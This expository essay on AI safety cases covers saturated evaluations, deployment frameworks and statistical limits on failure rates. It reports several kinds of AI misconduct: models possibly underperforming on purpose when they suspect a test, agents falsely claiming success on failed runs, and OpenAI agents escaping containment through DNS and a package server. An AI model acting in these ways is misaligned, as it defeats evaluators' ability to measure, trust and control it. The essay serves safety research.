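A test can't support an inability argument if the model passes it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the test report published with the model, Anthropic stated that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of autonomy, meaning that it passed them almost completely. A model slightly above a saturated test's level and one far above it get the same score, so the test no longer shows whether the model has the capability that the argument says it lacks.

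Without useful tests, a developer has to find other evidence. The February risk report used a survey about use of the model, which METR considered little help in judging the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field.

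Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR would have needed to write harder tasks to put an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model occasionally misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. Once a test has saturated, evaluators may learn more from how a model fails than from how often it passes.

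By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated too, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

A test can be hard enough and still miss C, because a model that suspects a test might deliberately do badly. The possibility is hard to dismiss when a model considers that it might be in a test in nearly every case, as one did in AISI's alignment tests. A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose testers think at first that a model is as likely as not to have C, and that a model without C always fails the test:

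| Chance that a model with C fails anyway | Chance that the model has C, after it fails |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

In the last row every model fails, so the result is useless as evidence. The same table applies if a capable model fails because the testers gave it a poor harness or too little time. Success is much harder to fake than failure, at least once testers have ruled out cheating, so test awareness weakens evidence of inability far more than evidence of capability.

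Clymer and colleagues' answer is to first train the model on the test tasks, for example with human demonstrations. A model that still fails after that probably lacks the skill. This seems the best remedy available, though it also assumes that the training reliably brings out whatever the model can do.

### The model failed the tests

This premise is true only of one model at one time, though it sounds like the safest of the four because anyone can check the results. AISI's December 2026 results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks), showed how suddenly this can change.

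In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range called The Last Ones, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. In AISI's tests, a newer version completed that range in six of ten attempts and a second range in three of ten. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave the models only a goal, which was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of an administrator in the research part of the network.

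AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the outcome. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

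AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. OpenAI had rated Sol's cyber capability "High", one level below "Critical". OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-secured real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet that threshold.

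One reason for such a sudden change may be that a long attack has many steps. Suppose it has 30 and failing any one ends the attempt. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack in about 0.1% of runs. At 95% per step it completes 21%, and at 99% it completes 74%. Real agents can retry a step, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a fairly steady improvement could look like a jump from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding. A tester who records how far each failed run got would have more warning than one who records only that the run failed.

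*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists caveats that weaken the conclusion that the two models could break into a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no person or AI system responded to the attacks, and one set of Windows protections was disabled for technical reasons. AISI had also intended the models to break into the outer systems before reaching protected services, but a misconfigured router let them skip that step.

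The caveats matter less when the test is used to show that a model can't do something. Such a test should be easier than the harm it stands in for, because a model that fails the easier task should also fail the harder one. Sol failed even with the router's help. However, Zero Energy was harder than many real targets in other ways, because it was small, carefully secured and free of outdated systems. Sol's failures are therefore some evidence that it couldn't break into a network like this one, but not that it couldn't break into an ordinary company.

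### Nothing added later supplies C

Developers test a model with a particular harness and budget, but users can choose others. AISI notes that a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve on its results. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so a tester who budgeted 42 hours per run would have recorded at least half of its successes as failures. A tester who budgeted one working day per run might well have concluded that the model lacked the capability.

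In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer leaves a margin for a year of expected gains from better harnesses and prompts, and for some further training, and has to write a new safety case once the real gains exceed that margin. Clymer and colleagues suggest either arguing that harness improvements will be too small to matter, or watching for them and reassessing. The first option looks weak for agents, since changing the harness alone can raise a score considerably, as it did for Grok 4.

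A margin also works only if the developer can act when it runs out. If anyone can download a model, nobody can track every addition to it or withdraw it, so the premise has to hold for as long as people use the model.

### Why a finding of low risk expires

One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that outside measures would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It cites its experience with earlier models as evidence that the new ones are unlikely to have such severe misalignment unnoticed. That inference works only if new models go wrong in roughly the ways old ones did. Anthropic lists among the section's limitations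 that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Three METR researchers assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They judged that Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

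METR's review was fairly lightweight, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

METR had in effect accepted Anthropic's conclusion on the strength of an inability argument. To see why such a conclusion expires, split the risk into three factors:

probability of catastrophe = chance that the model is capable of it × chance that a capable model would act that way × chance that nothing stops it

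If the first factor is 1%, the second 10% and the third 50%, the risk is 0.05%. If the next model is certainly capable and nothing else changes, the risk is 5%, a hundred times as high, even though the new model behaves no worse than the old one.

It also becomes much more important to know the two other factors. If the chance of acting harmfully were 1% instead of 10%, the risk would be 0.005% before the change and 0.5% after it. While the model is incapable, the risk is small with either figure. Once it is capable, the decision to deploy may depend on which figure is right, and METR thought Anthropic's evidence couldn't settle that.

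METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low and argued that this assessment would also cover future models within a stated scope. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research by the July models had been low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

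### What clean test runs prove

Once a model is capable of harm, developers need evidence about how it behaves, and the most obvious evidence is a long series of tests without a severe failure. The strength of that evidence is easy to calculate. If the true rate of severe failure is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

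(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. So after 300 runs without a severe failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. The confidence level means that if the true rate were higher, 300 runs would include at least one severe failure more than 95% of the time.

| Clean runs | Failure rate still allowed | Severe failures this would mean in 10,000 uses |
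|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Agent B from the first harm calculation deletes user data in 2% of runs, so it has only a 0.2% chance of completing 300 runs without a deletion. Agent A, from the same calculation, deletes data in 0.1% of runs and has a 74% chance. The test would almost certainly detect the problem in B, but a company that saw no deletions from A could easily believe that A never deletes anything. If A did delete data once in the 300 runs, the upper limit on its deletion rate would rise from 1% to about 1.6%.

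A limit on the failure rate calculated from clean runs depends on three conditions, any of which can fail even when every run looks clean. First, the runs have to be independent. If the failure depends on the task, ten attempts at each of 30 tasks may provide little more evidence than 30 runs. Second, the grader has to detect severe failures. If it catches only 80% of them, 300 clean runs still allow a severe failure rate of up to 1.25%. Third, and most importantly, the tests have to resemble real use. In BACKDROP, Claude Fable 5.1 falsely claimed success far more often when everyday hazards were present, so a limit calculated from the runs without hazards would have been far too low for the runs with them. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test creates the same problem, and repeating the same test doesn't solve it.

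The calculation also applies to capability tests, where the rare event is a success. A model that fails all ten attempts at a cyber range could still have a success rate of up to 26%. At that rate, an attacker who let it try ten more times would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. Ten failures are therefore weak evidence for an inability argument if attackers can keep trying.

For the most serious harms, no realistic number of tests is enough to show that the risk is acceptably low. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a whole deployment period. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 3,000 such periods without a catastrophe. The objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is one in 10 million per year, which would take about 30 million years of operation without a failure to support.

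The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a way around this limit. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hope of using the structure of what a model has learned to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, without needing an example of such a failure. ARC still has to develop most of the methods this would need. Until someone succeeds, a developer whose model can do serious harm has to support claims about very rare failures with evidence other than counts of observed failures.

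## Revising a safety case when failures change

A safety case covers one system in one setting for a limited time, so a developer should decide in advance what would make it out of date. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues listed as an open research question when and how to update a safety case after deployment. Engineers and AI companies have since given several answers, but most tie revisions to a date, a new release or an incident. An agent may start to fail in different ways between releases and long before any incident, and error profiles could help a developer notice the change.

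### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case is linked to current measurements, so that when a measurement is bad, the developer has to re-examine the part of the argument that depends on it. Cârlan and colleagues proposed this for frontier AI in 2024, borrowing methods from self-driving cars. The link is made with safety performance indicators, each a metric that is tied to one claim and compared with a threshold. For the claim that an agent rarely deletes user data, the indicator might be deletions per 10,000 runs, with a threshold of two. If the agent exceeds that threshold, the developer has to withdraw the claim and recheck every conclusion that rests on it.

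In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Zacchi (2026) proposes that confidence in a claim should grow gradually while the indicator stays within its threshold and drop at once when it doesn't. That seems right for severe failures, since one deletion is much stronger evidence than one clean run. But Zacchi's rule is deliberately not Bayesian, so the size of the drop depends partly on the engineer's choices.

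*CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, points out that the monitors behind such systems typically report only whether a system violated a constraint, not how probable a failure is. A month without a violation could mean a failure rate of one in a thousand or one in a million, depending on how much the agent was used.

Rewriting the whole case after every change would take a lot of work. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes an existing method, ReASSURE, for identifying which parts of a case an update affects and prioritizing which evidence to replace. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that each round of testing should update the case automatically. They also point out that a company that builds on another developer's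 model may not control when that model changes, or even hear about it.

An agent can change without any update to its model because it stores information between sessions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends checking that a running agent still has the properties its developer validated, using monitors that don't rely on the agent's own reports. The BACKDROP results support not relying on those reports, since agents claimed success in most of their failed runs.

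### What the companies commit to

OpenAI has published the most detail. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it is not yet promising to produce them.

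In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages. A model has to pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. The stages rely on different protections:

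| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Real work by staff, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

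The safety argument therefore relies mainly on containment at first, then depends more on the model being trustworthy as the model moves out of isolation. A failure that isolation makes harmless during research could be serious once staff use the model, so each review should reconsider failures that earlier reviews accepted.

OpenAI has had to revise its safeguards because of a new failure. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and blocked the route at two independent layers. It can now cut off a research model's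 output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This is good evidence that a company will reopen its safety argument after a model fails in a new way.

OpenAI also has rules for slower changes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must make updates if a model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise the risk. The company also formally reviews the framework at least every 12 months. It is hard to decide which changes are material, and a rise in accuracy is a poor guide.

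Anthropic revises its argument by publishing new risk reports, as it did when it raised its rating for misalignment in August 2026.

Google DeepMind relies more on regular testing. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, it releases a model externally only after judging the model's capabilities acceptable against its critical capability levels, the points at which a capability could become dangerous. Its tests also have alert thresholds set below those levels. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular tests won't reach the critical level either. DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro applied to the model's "immediate successors" within four months.

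Barrett and colleagues object that this boundary isn't tied to anything measurable. They want a safety case to list the events that would reopen it, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. They also want it to state the model version, setting and capability thresholds beyond which it no longer applies. These conditions are more useful than an expiry date, which gives no protection if a jump like the one on AISI's Zero Energy range comes first.

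### A limit for each severe failure

None of these commitments sets a maximum rate for each kind of failure. Such limits and the other rules below are inferences from the evidence on error profiles, not proposals from the companies or from the research on dynamic safety cases.

The more dangerous of two agents can pass a safety case that uses only a pass-rate threshold. In the earlier harm calculation, agent C passed more tasks than agent A but deleted data in 1% of tasks, compared with 0.1% for A. Both would meet a pass-rate threshold of 80%, but C would fail a separate limit of 0.3% on deletions.

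A company could set limits like these, which are invented:

| Failure mode | Limit, share of runs | Response if the agent exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | 15% | Improve the agent in the next release |
| Silent wrong result | 5% | Have staff check every result |
| Deletion of user data | 0.3% | Remove the permission to delete |

The last column matters as much as the limits, because a developer that hasn't decided what to do when an agent exceeds a limit will be tempted to raise the limit.

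Testing the deletion limit at 95% confidence takes about 1,000 runs if none has a deletion, or about 1,600 if one does. The same runs can test every failure mode, but each extra limit adds another chance of wrongly concluding that the agent meets it. To be 95% confident about ten limits together, a developer can require 99.5% confidence in each. This changes the 3 in the 3 ÷ *n* rule to 5.3 and raises the number of clean runs needed from 1,000 to about 1,800. That many runs is practical for deletions, but testing that catastrophes stay below one in a million would take millions of clean runs, which is not.

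### When a better agent does more work

Even a falling failure rate can go with rising harm if people give the agent more to do. Suppose an agent returns silent errors on 26% of its tasks, and an upgrade cuts this to 12%. The company trusts the new version more and raises its workload from 100 tasks a day to 1,000:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Silent errors, share of tasks | 26% | 12% |
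| Silent errors a day | 26 | 120 |
| Errors left if staff check 50 tasks a day | 13 | 114 |

The error rate has more than halved, but the company now gets nearly five times as many silent errors. The last row assumes that staff find every error in the tasks they check. They still have time to check only 50 tasks, so the number of errors that get past them rises almost ninefold.

To keep silent errors at 26 a day, the company could give the new version at most about 217 tasks, or wait until the error rate fell to 2.6%. A limit on the rate alone would miss this problem. For failures that add up, a safety case should also limit the number per day or month:

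highest acceptable rate = acceptable number of failures a day ÷ tasks a day

A large rise in use would then reopen the case even if neither the model nor the harness had changed.

More errors from the agent don't always mean more errors overall. If people used to do the other 900 tasks and made silent errors on 15% of them, the old total was 26 + 135 = 161 a day, and the change reduces it to 120. The total falls if the human error rate was above about 10.4%. If nobody did those tasks before, all 94 extra errors are new, although the company also benefits from the extra work. A safety case should therefore state what the agent is replacing.

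### Tests near the edge of ability

Item response theory suggests how hard test items should be to warn a developer of a dangerous capability before an agent has it. Under the Rasch model, an agent passes an item two points above its ability about 12% of the time, or six times in 50 attempts. If the next version is one point stronger, it should pass about 13 times. On an item four points above the first agent's ability, the same improvement would raise the expected number of passes from about one to about two, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

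Warning items should therefore be just above an agent's present ability, and the developer has to add harder ones as agents improve. One rule might be to revise an inability argument once the agent passes a quarter of its attempts at these items, well before it passes reliably. For long tasks such as cyber ranges, the simplest warning items are their separate stages.

Some tests can no longer give a useful estimate of an agent's ability. Suppose a test has 100 items of equal difficulty and discrimination 1. An agent that passes half of them has an ability estimate with a standard error of 0.2. An agent four points higher on the ability scale should pass about 98%, and its standard error is about 0.75, so the test can barely distinguish it from an agent one point higher. A developer that required a standard error of at most 0.5 would have to stop using this test once an agent passed more than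 about 96% of the items or fewer than about 4%.

Beyond that point, the safety case should describe the capability as unknown, not as low or unchanged. By the same rule, DeepMind's assumption about models developed between tests would be reasonable only if the last tests included items hard enough to show how far the model was from the critical level. Following this rule could be difficult, since METR has already struggled to write tasks hard enough for the latest models. But without it, a developer could keep citing a saturated test as evidence of safety.

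### New releases and new harnesses

At each release, someone should read a fresh sample of failed runs without a fixed list of failure modes. With a list drawn up for an older agent, the reader would put new kinds of failure into old categories or "other". If a kind of failure makes up at least 5% of all failures, a random sample of 60 failed runs has at least a 95% chance of including it. A sample this size will probably miss rare disasters. It should also include some passing runs, because a run can pass even when the agent has deleted something it shouldn't have. OpenAI already does something similar before a public release, when it reviews the warnings from internal use for changes in the model's behaviour.

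A new harness should also trigger tests, even if the model stays the same. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that pre-release testing misses a growing share of progress because improvements increasingly come from outside the model. They describe three sources:

- **More computing power at the time of use.** A technique for getting more out of each question let Qwen3-4B, a small model, match the larger reasoning model o3-mini at its high setting.
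- **Better systems around the model.** Google's Big Sleep, which gives a model a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability.
- **Restricted assets.** A government could combine a model with classified data that the developer's testers never see.

A developer can rerun its most important tests whenever it changes its own harness, tools or reasoning budget, but it can't test every system its users might build. Goemans and colleagues suggest estimating what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time, and combining that estimate with monitoring after release. They acknowledge the opposing view that the model itself may remain the main constraint, and say they want to add to model testing, not replace it.

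The tests are still worth running even if the opposing view is right about average capability, because a new harness could, for example, make an agent worse at handling payments without changing its pass rate.

### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI have taken the name from safety engineering without most of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the case when design begins and maintain it until they retire the system. Frontier AI researchers mostly make the case after a model exists, by arguing that tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not because it passed its tests. They warn of "paper safety", in which the case only confirms a decision already made.

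This objection also applies to limits for each failure mode, which measure a danger without removing it. Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce its probability or severity, and finally have someone accept responsibility for the remaining risk. For data deletion, they would ask whether the agent needs delete permission at all before asking how often it deletes the wrong thing. Removing the permission takes less effort than 1,000 test runs and is much more reliable.

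Removing hazards is harder when they come from the model itself. An engineer knows which design choices stop an engine from failing when it hits a bird, but nobody knows which training choices would stop an agent from returning silent errors. A safety case for an agent will therefore have to rely more on testing than one in aviation does. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods may not transfer, and they credit the existing research with rigorous testing. They propose a hazard log, a running record of each danger and the action taken on it, which would suit error profiles well. Each severe failure mode could have an entry with its current rate, its limit and a person responsible for it.

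Barrett and colleagues' review of DeepMind's safety case shows that a soundly structured case can still leave out important failures. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the review. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because that would take awareness of its situation and stealth equal to that of the best humans. The reviewers found moderate evidence that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tests of these abilities, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use.

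They also challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents that involved no stealth. They don't directly refute a claim about deliberate sabotage, but they show how much damage one change can do once it gets past ordinary checks. An agent with the same access could cause such damage simply by being unreliable, and even a well-supported safety case about scheming wouldn't cover that failure.

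Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing its argument, attribute the gaps to the state of the field, and acknowledge that DeepMind may have intended the case as research and not as the basis for a release. They had little contact with the company, but outside reviewers may get better access in future. OpenAI has begun a programme in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

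### Whether companies would act on a failed case

Another objection is that AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify very high confidence, at least if progress stays fast. It may take years of research to rule out hidden misalignment or to secure a model against the most capable governments. A company might reasonably think that pausing until this work was done would make the world less safe, because it would fall behind less careful rivals. So it would probably go ahead with a weaker case.

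The record so far is consistent with this. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks earlier in 2026, so companies stop when there is a specific problem to fix. But a two-week pause is very different from one that lasts until researchers solve an open problem.

Feakins and colleagues report Greenblatt's conclusion that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Limits for each failure mode are useful under either approach. They can give clear evidence that an agent has become more dangerous, though they can't show that a catastrophe is nearly impossible. A company can respond to that evidence by removing a permission or adding a check, without giving up the release.

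### Failures that aren't on the list

Finer measures could also make a developer overconfident. If the developer trains and tests an agent against ten listed failure modes, the agent may improve on those ten while an eleventh becomes more common without anyone noticing. A single pass rate reflects every failure the grader detects, including kinds nobody has named, so the developer should keep tracking it alongside the separate limits.

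OpenAI's incidents show how a narrow definition of failure can miss new failures. In July 2026, its models reached the internet through an internal server for software packages and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. In September, an agent got out through DNS. That escape would not have counted towards a limit on escapes through the package server. OpenAI's monitoring now looks for the outcome, a model reaching the internet, and stops the job automatically. A safety case should likewise define failure modes by the damage, such as lost data or an unauthorised payment, rather than by the mistake that led to it.

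A developer can also estimate how much its list is missing. A method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's uses the kinds of failure that appear exactly once in a sample:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of failures read

If reviewers read 200 failures and find six kinds that each appear once, about 3% of further failures should be of a kind they haven't seen. For an agent that fails 20% of its tasks, that is 0.6% of all tasks, or six a day at 1,000 tasks a day. The estimate applies only while the agent and its work stay the same, and it depends on how finely the reviewers divide the kinds. It doesn't measure how severe the unseen failures would be. Backups, narrow permissions and a quick way to stop the agent can limit the damage from unlisted failures.
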